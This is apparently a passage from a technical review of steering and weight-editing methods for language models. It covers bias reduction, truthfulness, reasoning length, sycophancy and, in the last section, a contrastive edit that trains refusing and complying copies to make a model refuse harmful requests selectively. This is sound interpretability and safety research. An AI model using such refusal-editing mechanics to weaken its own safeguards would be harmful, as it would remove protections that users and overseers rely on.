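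Li and colleagues' results for the 11 categories suggest that the lower answer rate accounts for only part of the apparent reduction in bias, although they conclude that it accounts for most. Dividing each category's ambiguous score by its answer rate gives the bias among the answers that name a person. This bias fell in 10 of the 11 categories, for example from 0.42 to 0.04 for socioeconomic status. If it had stayed the same, the lower answer rates would have reduced the average score by only about 0.04, rather than 0.143. Religion fits their conclusion best. Its score barely changed (0.075 to 0.072) because the answer rate fell from 84.5% to 48.5% while the bias among the remaining answers rose from 0.09 to 0.15.

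The problem also depends on the model and settings. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the same method lowered the disambiguated score in all six categories tested and hardly changed the answer rate in five of them. Across 99 combinations of settings, the answer rate accounted for a median of 4% of the change in how often models chose the stereotype option. It accounted for more than half of the change in 17% of the combinations.

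Li and colleagues argue that answers drop because the mean-difference direction is itself a direction for not committing to an answer, but their measurements are evidence against this. They estimated a non-commitment direction separately and removed it from the mean difference. If the two directions were the same, this would have left almost nothing. Instead, the cosine between the mean difference before and after the removal was 0.997–0.999, which means the non-commitment direction was at least 85 degrees from the mean difference.

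A simpler explanation is that the mean difference compares only the two people, so its construction doesn't limit its effect on the third option, "unknown". Removing it raised the log-probability of "unknown" by 1.2 to 6.7 at every layer tested. General damage to the model may also have contributed. On one question about religion, the log-probabilities of the two people fell from −0.85 and −3.44 to −10.24 and −7.77, while the log-probability of "Not known" rose from −18.23 to −6.88. The three values ended up much closer together, which could happen if the model had partly lost the ability to use the text.

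### GCD

Gradient-Constrained Direction Design (GCD), the alternative that Li and colleagues propose, starts from the answers' logits. For each question in a training set, three backward passes give the gradients of the logits for the stereotype option, the other person and "unknown". Averaging over questions gives $\bar g_S$, $\bar g_A$ and $\bar g_U$. GCD subtracts the first from the second and removes whatever lies along the third:

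$$w \propto \big(I - \hat g_U \hat g_U^\top\big)(\bar g_A - \bar g_S)$$

where $\hat g_U$ is $\bar g_U$ scaled to length one, and $w$ is scaled to length one as well. If $\bar g_A - \bar g_S = (3, 1)$ and $\bar g_U$ points along the second axis, the constraint leaves $(3, 0)$, so $w = (1, 0)$. A small step along $w$ then leaves the logit of "unknown" unchanged on average.

Li and colleagues applied the same projection, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to both directions. As in the two-factor formula for a weight edit, this changes the logit difference between the other person and the stereotype option by about $-\alpha\,(w\cdot h)\,(w\cdot g)$, where $g = \bar g_A - \bar g_S$. The factor $w\cdot g$ is positive by construction, but $w\cdot h$ can have either sign, so removing $w$ may increase the preference for the stereotype option.

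The cosine between the mean difference and $w$ averaged −0.016 and stayed between −0.096 and 0.025 in all 11 categories. That is about as close to perpendicular as two random vectors typically are. On NormBank, by comparison, the cosine between the mean difference and a gradient direction was 0.33.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B at $\alpha = 8$. The first three rows are averages over all 11 categories on question templates that Li and colleagues hadn't used to find the directions. The last two rows use directions found from questions about age. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

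| Measure | Unedited model | Mean difference | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in "unknown" answers (percentage points) | 0 | +7.05 | −0.49 |
| Change in preference for the stereotype option (percentage points) | 0 | −0.40 | −1.60 |
| Accuracy on disambiguated questions | 48.3% | 45.8% | 49.3% |
| Perplexity | 11.59 | 101.30 | 12.84 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.545 | 0.425 | 0.5375 |

GCD therefore distorted the answer rate about 14 times less and had a preference effect four times as large. But both ratios compare averages in which increases and decreases cancel. The average absolute change per category in the share of "unknown" answers was 7.6 points with the mean difference and 1.5 with GCD, a ratio of about five. The average absolute change in preference was 9.8 points with the mean difference and 2.9 with GCD, which reverses the ranking. GCD's effects were weaker but more consistent. The mean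 difference, for example, lowered the preference by 14.4 points for gender identity but raised it by 28.3 for socioeconomic status.

The constraint that gives GCD its name contributed little. On questions about age, Li and colleagues tried constraining the gradient of each of the other two options instead, and then removed the constraint entirely. At layer 18, the main layer in these tests, all four versions lowered the share of "unknown" answers by 0.9 points. They lowered the preference by 3.1 points with any of the constraints and by 2.5 without one. GCD's results therefore differed from those of the mean-difference direction because GCD uses gradients of the answers' logits.

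On the Llama model, GCD did no better than the mean difference, which had raised "unknown" answers by only 4.4 points. GCD reduced that increase to 0.2 points, but the preference change went from −5.0 points to +1.2.

### Equal strengths and unequal effects

The capability losses were measured at equal strengths, where the two directions can differ in their intended effect. At layer 18 and strength 8, on questions about age, the mean difference changed the preference by −13.2 points, while GCD changed it by −3.1. The mean difference also changed the answer rate more (2.9 points against 0.9). Per point of preference change, however, the answer rate changed by 0.22 points for the mean difference and 0.29 for GCD, so the mean difference was slightly more precise on this measure.

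The perplexities of 101.30 and 12.84 therefore come from edits with unequal effects on preference, the second less than a quarter of the first. At strength 2, the mean difference had a perplexity of only 14.55 and an MMLU accuracy of 0.535. Without the preference change at that strength, these figures don't show which method degrades the model less for the same effect. A curve of bias against task accuracy over a range of strengths, like the one in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), would be more informative.

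Edits of equal strength $\alpha$ can change the stream by different amounts, because the size of the change, $\alpha\,|d\cdot h|$, also depends on how far the activations $h$ lie along the direction $d$. A mean difference is computed from activations, so the activations may well lie further along it than along a gradient.

Strength 8 is also far outside the usual range for weight orthogonalization, where 1 means full removal. At 8, the projection reverses the stream's component along the direction and makes it seven times as large. The reversal matters because a direction can have a strong effect one way and a weak effect the other. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of mortgage decisions, found this asymmetry in models that approved applicants with Black- and White-associated names at similar rates. Steering the activations for White-associated names towards those for Black-associated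 names changed decisions, but the opposite steering had much less effect.

The choice of layer changes the ranking again. At layer 2, the mean difference lowered the preference by 10.2 points and changed the answer rate by only 0.3. GCD didn't lower the preference as much at any of the seven layers tested. At layer 26, however, the mean difference raised the preference by 17.0 points, so its effect is hard to predict without testing.

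The preference measure has a flaw that affects both methods. Li and colleagues label the same person as the stereotype option however a question is phrased. For "Who probably has an okay memory?", they label the grandmother as the stereotype option, although the stereotyped answer is the son. BBQ's scores correct for this, but the preference changes in the comparison apparently don't. For questions about age, the formula gives 0.06 with the uncorrected share of stereotype options, while the actual ambiguous score was 0.344.

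Averaged over both kinds of question, the uncorrected measure shows how often a model names one of the two groups, not how often it follows the stereotype. If the gradients use the same labels, as seems likely, the effects of stereotyping largely cancel in GCD's direction, leaving a push towards one group. NormBank had a similar problem when a fixed answer key turned a supposed judgment into a preference for one answer letter. The answer rate, perplexity and MMLU measurements don't depend on these labels.

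### GRADIEND

*GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) learns a direction in the space of weights instead of activations. Drechsel and Herbold hide the pronoun in sentences such as "Alice explained the vision as best she could" and have a model predict it. They calculate the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the weights twice, once with "she" as the target ($g_+$) and once with "he" ($g_-$). The difference $g_+ - g_-$ cancels what the two predictions have in common, such as the need for a pronoun.

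A small network then learns to predict this difference from $g_+$ alone, but all the information has to pass through a single number $f$:

$$f = \tanh(w_e^\top g_+ + b_e), \qquad g_+ - g_- \approx f\,w_d + b_d$$

The vectors $w_e$, $w_d$ and $b_d$ have one entry for each weight of the model, and $b_e$ is a single number. Training pushes $f$ towards 1 for one gender and −1 for the other. To edit the model, Drechsel and Herbold choose a value of $f$ and a step size $\alpha$ and add the network's output to the weights:

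$$W' = W + \alpha\,(f\,w_d + b_d)$$

In its basic form, GRADIEND edits all the weights except those of the final prediction layer, so it selects a direction but not a part of the network.

Drechsel and Herbold checked whether $f$ responds only to gender by hiding neutral words that were never targets during the network's training. The value of $f$ tended to stay near zero for these words, though less reliably in some models. Three training runs with different random seeds gave almost identical values in GPT-2 and two Llama models. In BERT-base, an older model that fills in hidden words, one of the three runs failed to separate the genders. These controls test how well the method recognises gender, but not the side effects of the edit.

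Drechsel and Herbold tried 240 combinations of $f$ and $\alpha$ for the edit and chose the one with the highest product of general language ability, balance between female and male names, and total probability of any name. They ranked the edited models against other debiasing methods on two bias tests, with 1 for the best method and 0 for the worst. The gender edit's average rank across seven models was 0.46, compared with 0.17 for the unedited models. On average, the edit did not change scores on the language benchmark GLUE and lowered scores on the harder SuperGLUE by 0.63 points.

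INLP, which repeatedly trains linear classifiers and removes the directions they find, ranked higher at 0.67, and combining it with GRADIEND gave 0.88. INLP processes the model's embeddings afterwards and leaves the weights unchanged. One of the two bias tests measures associations between those embeddings, which may favour INLP. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether gradients or activations give the better direction for a weight edit.

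The edits worked less well for race and religion. No method significantly improved results on the embedding test for either, and one GRADIEND edit for race lowered a language-modelling score by 5.45 points. Drechsel and Herbold attribute the weaker results partly to less carefully controlled training sentences.

An edit that balances predictions on the selection measure can also have strange effects. In GPT-2, the chosen edit raised the average probability of female names from 2.8% to 17.2% and of male names from 8.9% to 13.0%. Before the edit, the ten most likely continuations of "The man worked as a" included "waiter", "mechanic" and "police". Afterwards, the top three were "waitress", "prostitute" and "nurse". The edit made the continuations for men and women more alike mainly by giving men jobs that the model had associated with women. One bias score improved from 62.65 to 59.11, where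 50 is balanced, but the result on the embedding test got slightly worse.

Evidence on whether the edit survives further training is mixed. Drechsel and Herbold trained five edited models on a task about what pronouns refer to. In four of them, this training removed most of the bias on the first test even without the edit, so those models provide little evidence about whether the edit survives. In GPT-2, training alone left the score almost unchanged, and training after the edit brought it from 59.11 to 57.93. The improvement on that test survived, but the embedding score rose from 14.7 to 36.8, which means more bias. The edit's effect also depended on word order in RoBERTa, another model that fills in hidden words. It balanced "woman" and "man" when a question listed them in one order but overcorrected when the order was reversed.

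Later work gives some evidence that changing one feature can affect related ones. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) used GRADIEND to learn weight changes that replace one German article with another for a particular gender and case. These changes often affected articles for other genders and cases, and the neurons most affected by different changes overlapped substantially. A gradient from a narrow set of sentences can therefore select weights that the model also uses elsewhere.

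Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *The GRADIEND Python Package*, also tested edits restricted to fewer weights. Before training, they kept only the weights with the largest average gradients, typically the top 10%. The edit's effect on article probabilities stayed about the same until they excluded nearly all the weights from the edit, and moderately pruned edits often did at least as well as the full one. The package uses the largest step that keeps language ability close to the original, so the pruned edits matched the full edit without a looser limit on side effects. The test covered one German feature with one random seed, and it didn't measure whether pruning reduced the effects on other articles.

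## Choosing heads and neurons by alignment or by causal effect

Two recent methods restrict a weight edit to selected heads and neurons without computing any gradient of the output. Both score a component by its alignment, which is how far it writes along a mean-difference direction. They leave out the other factor of the two-factor formula, the output's sensitivity to a push along that direction. A third method chooses heads by their effect on whole answers, so its results help show whether the omission matters.

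### Edits sized by alignment

In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) compute a separate mean-difference direction for the attention block and the MLP block of every layer, using what the block writes during the model's own answers with and without a property. Let $d$ be this direction scaled to length one, $W$ a head's output matrix or a neuron's output vector, and $\bar z$ the component's average input. The component's score is a cosine:

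$$s = \cos(d,\, W\bar z)$$

A positive score means that the component writes along $d$ on average, and a negative score means that it writes against $d$. Each component then gets a change of the form

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, d\,k^\top, \qquad k = \frac{W^\top d}{\|W^\top d\|}$$

The edit is a rank-1 update, because everything it adds to the output lies along a single vector, $d$. The vector $k$ determines which inputs trigger the change. On an input $z$, the component writes $\|W^\top d\|\,k^\top z$ along $d$, and the edit adds $\lambda\,k^\top z$. So the edit multiplies whatever the component writes along $d$ by $1 + \lambda/\|W^\top d\|$ and leaves the rest of its output unchanged.

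To set the sizes $\lambda_i$, Sun and colleagues maximise the total alignment minus a penalty:

$$\sum_i s_i\lambda_i - \rho\sum_i\Big(\alpha|\lambda_i| + \tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lambda_i^2\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. The setting $\alpha$ balances a term that reduces small edits to exactly zero against a term that holds down large ones. For a positive $\lambda_i$ the derivative is $s_i - \rho\alpha - \rho(1-\alpha)\lambda_i$. Setting it to zero, and treating negative scores as the mirror image, gives the soft-thresholding rule

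$$\lambda = \text{sign}(s)\,\frac{\max(|s| - \rho\alpha,\ 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\rho = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold $\rho\alpha$ and the denominator are both 0.2. A component with a score of 0.6 gets $\lambda = (0.6 - 0.2)/0.2 = 2$. One with a score of 0.1 is below the threshold and is unchanged. One with a score of −0.3 gets $\lambda = -(0.3 - 0.2)/0.2 = -0.5$. On average, both edits push the stream along $d$, because the first component now writes more along $d$ and the third writes less against it.

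Weight orthogonalization is the special case $\lambda = -\|W^\top d\|$:

$$\Delta W = -\|W^\top d\|\; d\,\frac{(W^\top d)^\top}{\|W^\top d\|} = -dd^\top W$$

The threshold rule reaches this value only by coincidence, because it calculates $\lambda$ from the score and ignores $\|W^\top d\|$. The component with $\lambda = -0.5$ is exactly orthogonalized if $\|W^\top d\|$ is 0.5. If the norm is 2, the component loses only a quarter of what it writes along $d$. If the norm is 0.25, the multiplier is −1, which flips the component's output along $d$ from negative to positive without changing its size.

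The cosine also does not measure how much a component writes. A neuron's score depends only on the angle between its output vector and $d$ and on the sign of its average activation, so a neuron that is barely active can score as high as one that is always active.

Sun and colleagues tried the plain dot product instead, and the edited models collapsed. One Qwen reasoning model wrote 21 tokens per answer and got 0.13% of answers right. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to layers with large activations, which dominate the unnormalized scores. But $\lambda$ grows with the score, so larger scores also mean larger edits. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models collapsed because the components were poorly chosen or because the edits were too strong.

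### Truthfulness and reasoning length

The truthfulness experiments used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model scored a point when it gave the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. To measure side effects, Sun and colleagues averaged accuracy on school mathematics, programming and commonsense questions. At equal accuracy on those three tests, Steer2Edit improved truthfulness by 9.8% over the best of three run-time steering methods. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B.

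| Version | TruthfulQA | Average of the three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| Steer2Edit | 53.1% | 62.7% |
| Steer2Edit, answers relabelled by another judge | 50.6% | 66.3% |
| Same number of components, hard cut-off | 51.3% | 58.2% |
| Every component edited | 58.0% | 0.0% |

The model in the last row failed every question on the other tests but had the highest truthfulness score. Damage alone can therefore raise the score, which makes the rise from 40.3% to 53.1% weaker evidence of truthfulness than it looks. The edit also improved the score on a separate hallucination benchmark, from 41.5% to 54.2%.

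In the third row, Sun and colleagues changed only the labels behind the direction. They rebuilt it with labels from a second judge model, which agreed with the first on 84% of the answers. The truthfulness gain shrank slightly, but the loss on the other tests disappeared. Replacing the soft threshold with a hard cut-off lowered scores on those tests by 4.5 points, so the data behind a direction can affect precision about as much as the rule for distributing the edit.

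Sparsity didn't help in Gemma-2-2B, where the version that edited every component did slightly better than Steer2Edit on both measures (58.0% against 57.0% for truthfulness, 45.1% against 44.4% on the other tests). This is likely because Steer2Edit didn't edit Gemma's neurons, so the dense version probably edited only the attention heads. In Llama, the dense version could also change hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the size of that edit may explain the collapse.

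The direction for reasoning length came from the shortest and longest 5% of a model's answers to school math problems. At equal accuracy, the edit shortened reasoning by 12.2% more than the best steering method. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the edit cut average reasoning on MATH-500 from 6,675 tokens to 4,045.

The edit seems to have reduced accuracy on harder questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the edited Qwen model was right 44.4% of the time and used 5,299 tokens on average. A variant that took $k$ from the weight matrix alone, without using $d$, shortened reasoning much less. On GPQA, it was right 67.5% of the time and used 8,780 tokens.

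The best truthfulness edits changed a small number of attention heads, while the best edits for reasoning length changed many neurons across many layers. The search range for the threshold $\rho\alpha$ was correspondingly higher for heads in Gemma (0.23 to 0.48) than for neurons in Qwen (0.03 to 0.16).

### Orthogonalizing the components that write along a direction

SWEET keeps full orthogonalization and uses alignment only to decide where to apply it. Fu and colleagues add an irrelevant condition to a math problem without changing its answer. For each model, they collect 20 problems that it solves in the original form but gets wrong in the altered form, and extract two directions from these pairs.

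Fu and colleagues compute the token-level direction by comparing activations while the model reads the same answer after each version of the problem, at the positions where its predictions differ most between the two versions. They compute the sequence-level direction by comparing average activations over the answers the model writes to each version. For both, they divide each coordinate's average difference by a measure of its spread across pairs, which favours coordinates that shift consistently.

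They then average $d^\top c$, the amount a component writes along the direction $d$, over tokens and answers. They rank heads and neurons separately and consider only components with a positive average. Like the score that made Steer2Edit collapse, this one is an unnormalized dot product. It is probably safer here because it doesn't set the size of the edit, and a projection can't remove more than the component writes along $d$.

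Fu and colleagues tested five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 53.7% to 65.5% on altered problems and from 65.2% to 67.2% on the originals. But Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the originals fell from 76.7% to 74.0%, and on AIME competition problems it fell from 54.4% to 40.0%. The accuracy tests covered only mathematics, so they don't show how the edit affects other abilities.

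The successful edit also changed many components. It orthogonalized every head with a positive score against the sequence-level direction and the top quarter of positive-scoring neurons against the token-level direction. In Qwen3-4B, 824 heads, about 70% of the total, had positive scores. SWEET's results are therefore not evidence that editing a few components is enough.

Smaller edits did worse in most of the calibration tests. Fu and colleagues measured how far accuracy at each setting fell below each model's best. For neurons and the token-level direction, the shortfall was 6.2 points when editing the top 0.01% of positive scorers, 0.8 when editing the top 25%, and 2.3 when editing all of them. For heads and the sequence-level direction, 25% and 100% tied. Qwen3-4B was an exception. Editing 41 heads gave 94% accuracy on original problems and 88% on altered ones, while editing all 824 gave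 93% and 79%. Each figure comes from only 100 problems.

The sign of the score may matter more than its exact size. Fu and colleagues also adapted ThinkEdit, an earlier weight-editing method, and applied it to different shares of all heads, regardless of the sign of their scores. On 85 calibration problems, each in both versions, the unedited models averaged 77.3%. Editing 5% of the heads with ThinkEdit raised the average to 81.5%, but editing all of them lowered it to 64.7%. Using SWEET to edit every head with a positive score gave 82.7% on the same problems. Heads with negative scores write against the unwanted direction, so weakening them could remove a useful correction, though the two procedures also differ in other ways.

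### How much the choice of components contributed

Fu and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the direction mattered more than the choice of components. Several of their methods used the same sequence-level direction in different ways. The table averages the results over the five models.

| Method | Altered problems | Original problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 53.7% | 65.2% |
| Direction added to the stream at run time | 60.2% | 68.4% |
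| Steer2Edit with this direction | 60.1% | 67.3% |
| SWEET, heads only, with this direction | 61.1% | 67.9% |
| SWEET, neurons only, with the token-level direction | 63.5% | 65.3% |
| Full SWEET, both directions | 65.5% | 67.2% |

The three methods that share a direction score within about a point of each other, although one of them doesn't select components. The larger improvement came with the token-level direction. Each direction also worked on the other type of component. On altered problems, the token-level direction reached 60.6% when applied to heads, and the sequence-level direction reached 61.9% when applied to neurons.

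Part of SWEET's gain could come from cutting off reasoning that runs too long. Fu and colleagues stopped an unedited model after 4,096 tokens of reasoning and asked for its answer. This raised accuracy on altered problems to 62.4%, a gain of 8.7 points, compared with 11.8 for SWEET.

The token-level edit reduced the share of answers repeating the irrelevant condition's wording from 63.9% to 14.4%. Shorter reasoning doesn't obviously explain this drop, because the sequence-level edit also reduced excessive reasoning but left the share at 63.5%. The two directions therefore differ in a way that fits their construction, but showing that the selected components matter would require a comparison with randomly chosen heads and neurons.

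### Heads chosen by their effect on whole answers

In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) choose attention heads by how much each head changes the probability of a complete answer. For sycophancy, they ask a model to critique a haiku, with the user saying either "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku". For style, they instruct the model to answer the same question in prose or in verse. Each of these tasks has 50 pairs of prompts, with answers of about 128 tokens.

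Let $p$ be the original prompt with answer $r$, and $r'$ the answer to the contrasting prompt. A head's output is $z$ on the original prompt and $z'$ on the contrasting one. The score is

$$\log P(r' \mid p,\ z \leftarrow z') - \log P(r \mid p,\ z \leftarrow z')$$

where the arrow means that the experimenter replaces $z$ with $z'$. The score is high if patching this one head makes the contrasting answer likely compared with the original answer. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues measured it by activation patching, and separately estimated it from gradients by attribution patching. In another version they set the head's output to zero. For comparison, they also chose heads at random and by how well a probe on each head's output could tell the two kinds of example apart.

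They then changed the selected heads' activations at run time, without editing any weights. One method added the mean difference in each head's activations between the two kinds of prompt, and another replaced the head's output with its average on the contrasting prompts. They also trained a small module, ReFT, to produce the change. Llama-3.1-70B scored the answers, and an answer counted as a success only if it got top marks for the intended concept, relevance and fluency.

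The table shows success rates averaged across three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters and across 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads.

| Task and steering method | Patched effect | Gradient estimate | Zeroed heads | Probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, add mean difference | 76% | 76% | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| Sycophancy, replace with average | 63% | 64% | 26% | 62% | 51% |
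| Sycophancy, trained module | 51% | 49% | 36% | 50% | 40% |
| Verse, add mean difference | 36% | 37% | 26% | 15% | 14% |
| Verse, replace with average | 16% | 15% | 6% | 30% | 10% |
| Verse, trained module | 19% | 24% | 15% | 17% | 19% |

The gradient estimate did about as well as actual patching, so an editor could use it to choose heads with less compute. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) found similar agreement in Llama-3.1-70B, where the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.983 and their top 20 heads overlapped by 95%.

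Choosing heads by their effect helped most when steering added the mean difference. For verse, heads chosen this way succeeded more than twice as often as probe-chosen heads, which did hardly better than random ones. But when steering replaced each head's output with its average, probe-chosen heads succeeded almost twice as often as those chosen by effect. This is surprising, because replacing an output is closer to what patching measures. One possible reason is that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues multiplied the average by up to 10, which takes it far from any value used in the patching test.

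Other studies found that a probe can pick ineffective heads. In *COMPASS* (2026), steering the heads that best revealed whether an answer was correct helped little or not at all, and sometimes did harm. *COMPASS* instead scores heads by how far their contribution points towards a desired change in the logits. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) found that steering heads with a high risk score, a measure related to how steering redirects attention, had consistently stronger effects than steering the heads that best separated two classes.

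### Selection, strength and sparsity

Generative Causal Mediation compares the causally chosen heads with the same number of random heads, steered by the same method, so sparsity can't explain why the causally chosen heads do better. But each head has its own mean difference, so choosing different heads also changes the steering vectors. The causally chosen heads may do better simply because their vectors point in better directions.

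The causally chosen heads may also have longer vectors. Suppose a probe separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly at two heads, but the average outputs differ by 10 at one head and by 1 at the other. Both heads get the same probe score, but at the same steering factor, steering changes the first head's output ten times as much. Patching also makes a larger change there, so the first head's patching score will tend to be higher. Part of the benefit of causal selection could therefore come from stronger steering. With the trained module, which used vectors of equal length, the causally chosen heads had little or no advantage in most cases, though the training itself may also have compensated for a poor choice of heads.

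Control didn't require limiting steering to a few heads, since steering all heads with an unscaled vector often worked as well as steering a selected few with a vector scaled by a larger factor. On the haiku task, steering a random 3% of heads was enough to reach 100% success.

The side effects are a stronger argument against causal selection. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that the methods that located the smallest sets of relevant heads tended to cause the largest drops in accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test. Steering all heads at the lowest strength strongly affected the target behaviour with little loss on MMLU. The researchers didn't compare the selection methods at an equal success rate, so causally chosen heads may be more effective at a given setting without being more precise.

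The reported $p < 0.001$ overstates the certainty. The test treats 3,240 pairs of success rates as independent, but many of them come from the same 50 prompts at neighbouring strengths and numbers of heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had also used those prompts to choose the heads and calculate the vectors.

On new datasets, the best settings succeeded 20–80% of the time for verse and 10–30% for sycophancy. The new sycophancy prompts have experts state an opinion instead of asking about a poem, so the change in format may account for much of the drop. The measure of sycophancy is also narrow, because an answer counts as a success if it lists more flaws than the unsteered answer, whether or not the poem has them.

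The next table compares the controls in the three sets of experiments.

| Control or test | Sun and colleagues | Fu and colleagues | Sankaranarayanan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Components chosen by alignment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Components chosen by causal effect | No | No | Yes |
| Components chosen by a probe | Only with run-time steering | No | Yes |
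| Randomly chosen components | No | No | Yes |
| All components | Yes | All with positive scores | Yes |
| Random direction | No | No | No |
| Tests of unrelated abilities | Yes | No | Yes |

Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with probe-chosen heads on a different task, refusing harmful requests. The probe-chosen heads received an added vector at run time, while Steer2Edit changed weights. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either difference. None of the three groups applied the same weight edit to components chosen by alignment and to components chosen by causal effect.

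*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) comes closer to that comparison, though it uses run-time steering rather than a weight edit. For prompts with conflicting instructions, it selects heads by how far they write along the direction that directly raises a token's logit. Steering the heads that this score left out worked worse than steering a random half of all heads, and in some settings worse than no steering. A score based on the full gradient, which also includes effects through later layers, gave about the same results as the simpler score.

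That agreement may not extend to Steer2Edit or SWEET. A direction that raises a token's logit has a direct effect on the output by construction, so alignment with it already measures part of a head's causal effect. A mean-difference direction doesn't necessarily have such an effect. To test whether the missing sensitivity factor matters there, an experimenter would have to select equal numbers of components by alignment and by the two-factor score, orthogonalize each set against the same mean-difference direction, and compare the side effects at an equal intended effect.

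## Teaching a model to refuse selectively by editing a gradient-found circuit

A model can wrongly answer a harmful request or wrongly refuse a harmless one. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) edit a model's weights to make it refuse more harmful requests, while trying to keep it from refusing harmless ones. Their method, C-ΔΘ, edits only components with high gradient attribution scores, and they compare it with edits that lack this restriction. They measure the off-target effect as the share of harmless prompts the model refuses, so the experiments test fairly directly whether gradient selection makes a weight edit more precise.

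The tests cover six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and five categories of request: crime, hate, health advice, legal opinions and sexual content. Each category has 700 training prompts and 500 test prompts, and another 500 test prompts are harmless.

### Contrastive weight steering

C-ΔΘ builds on contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger introduced in 2025. An editor takes two copies of a model and fine-tunes them towards opposite behaviours. In this case, one copy learns to answer harmful prompts with openings such as "I must politely decline", and the other learns openings such as "Sure! Allow me to". With $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta^+$ and $\theta^-$ for the weights of the refusing and complying copies, the edit is

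$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-)$$

The subtraction cancels whatever both copies learned, such as starting with a stock phrase. If training raises a weight by 0.5 in the refusing copy and by 0.3 in the complying copy, the edit raises it by $0.2\alpha$. Changing the strength $\alpha$ requires no further training.

Kasliwal and colleagues also tried the refusing copy by itself. It refused nearly all harmful prompts, but also 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones, depending on the model and category. They tested this copy only at full strength, so these extra refusals may be due to the size of the change as much as to the missing subtraction.

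### From attribution scores to a mask

To find the components, Kasliwal and colleagues run the original model twice on each harmful prompt, once followed by a refusing opening and once by a complying one. The output measure is

$$m = \text{KL}(p_{\text{refuse}} \,\|\, p_{\text{current}})$$

Here $p_{\text{refuse}}$ is the next-token distribution after the refusing opening, and $p_{\text{current}}$ is the distribution when some activations come from the complying run instead. A component matters if swapping its activation raises $m$. EAP-IG, which scores edges by averaging gradients between two prompts, estimates this effect.

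Plain attribution patching would fail with this measure because every component would get a score of zero. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, in the unpatched refusing run, so its gradient there is also zero. EAP-IG avoids this by also taking gradients at points between the two runs. Kasliwal and colleagues use three points. If they space them as in the formula by Hanna and colleagues, one of the three is the refusing run, so each score depends on only two useful gradients.

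They average the absolute scores over prompts, rank all candidates across all layers, and keep the top 15% or 20%. A mask $\Pi$ then has a 1 for each weight in a selected component and a 0 for every other weight. While fine-tuning the two copies, they multiply the gradient of the training loss by the mask before each update:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \leftarrow \Pi \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

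The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A weight whose gradient is always zero never changes, so both copies keep the original weights outside the mask. Their difference is zero there, so the final edit changes only the selected components.

All candidates are in the output matrices of the MLP blocks. Each appears to be a row of such a matrix, although the paper calls it a column. The paper counts 4,096 candidates per block in Llama-3.1-8B, which matches the number of rows (the length of the residual stream) rather than the number of columns (14,336, one per neuron). A column is the output vector of one neuron, whereas a row determines one coordinate of the vector that the block adds to the stream, and all the block's neurons contribute to it. A 20% mask selects 25,395 candidates. If these are rows, they contain about 364 million weights, or 4.5% of the model, so the edit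 is restricted but not small.

### What the scores select

The paper's formulas score components by comparing two openings after the same harmful prompt, although the paper lists pairs of harmful and harmless prompts as a requirement for finding the circuit. The fine-tuning also uses only harmful prompts. Kasliwal and colleagues first use harmless prompts when they choose the strength $\alpha$, after they have fixed the mask and trained both copies. The method therefore has no way to avoid components that would also make the model refuse harmless requests. A second attribution score, computed on harmless prompts, could help identify those components.

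Another weakness of the output measure is that it compares the model's predictions after an opening that already contains the decision to refuse or comply. Grammar alone will make the word after "I'm unable to proceed" differ from the word after "Definitely! Here's the way to". Some of the selected components may therefore process the wording of these openings and have little to do with the decision, much as the gradients on NormBank selected a preference for an answer letter.

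The masks are consistent with this concern but don't confirm it. In Llama-3.1-8B, most selected components are in layers 1–6 and the last layer. On average, the masks for two categories share about 73% of their components, while two random masks of this size would share 20%. Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that the categories rely on a largely shared refusal mechanism. But they used the same set of openings for every category, which could also produce the overlap.

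Absolute scores are easier to justify here than for weight orthogonalization, because fine-tuning can adjust each component in whichever direction lowers the loss. But they still rank a component with erratic effects as high as one with consistent effects of the same size.

The paper's first version, from February 2026, selected a fixed share of components in every layer. The current version ranks components across all layers. This lets the mask concentrate where scores are highest, but it requires scores from different layers to be comparable. In Ye's sorting models, gradient-based scores tended to be too high for early heads and too low for late ones. A similar error could partly explain why the mask concentrates in layers 1–6.

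Limiting the candidates to MLP output matrices makes it simple to map a score to a set of weights. It also leaves the attention heads' weights unchanged. The edit can still change where later heads attend, but only by changing what earlier MLP blocks write to the residual stream.

### The comparison without a mask

The main baseline applies contrastive weight steering to the same output matrices but without a mask. Kasliwal and colleagues adjusted its strength in each setting so that the model refused roughly as many harmful prompts as it did with C-ΔΘ. They highlight the result for crime prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, where the model refused 83.6% of harmful prompts and 2.6% of harmless ones with the masked edit, compared with 86.0% and 15.4% without the mask.

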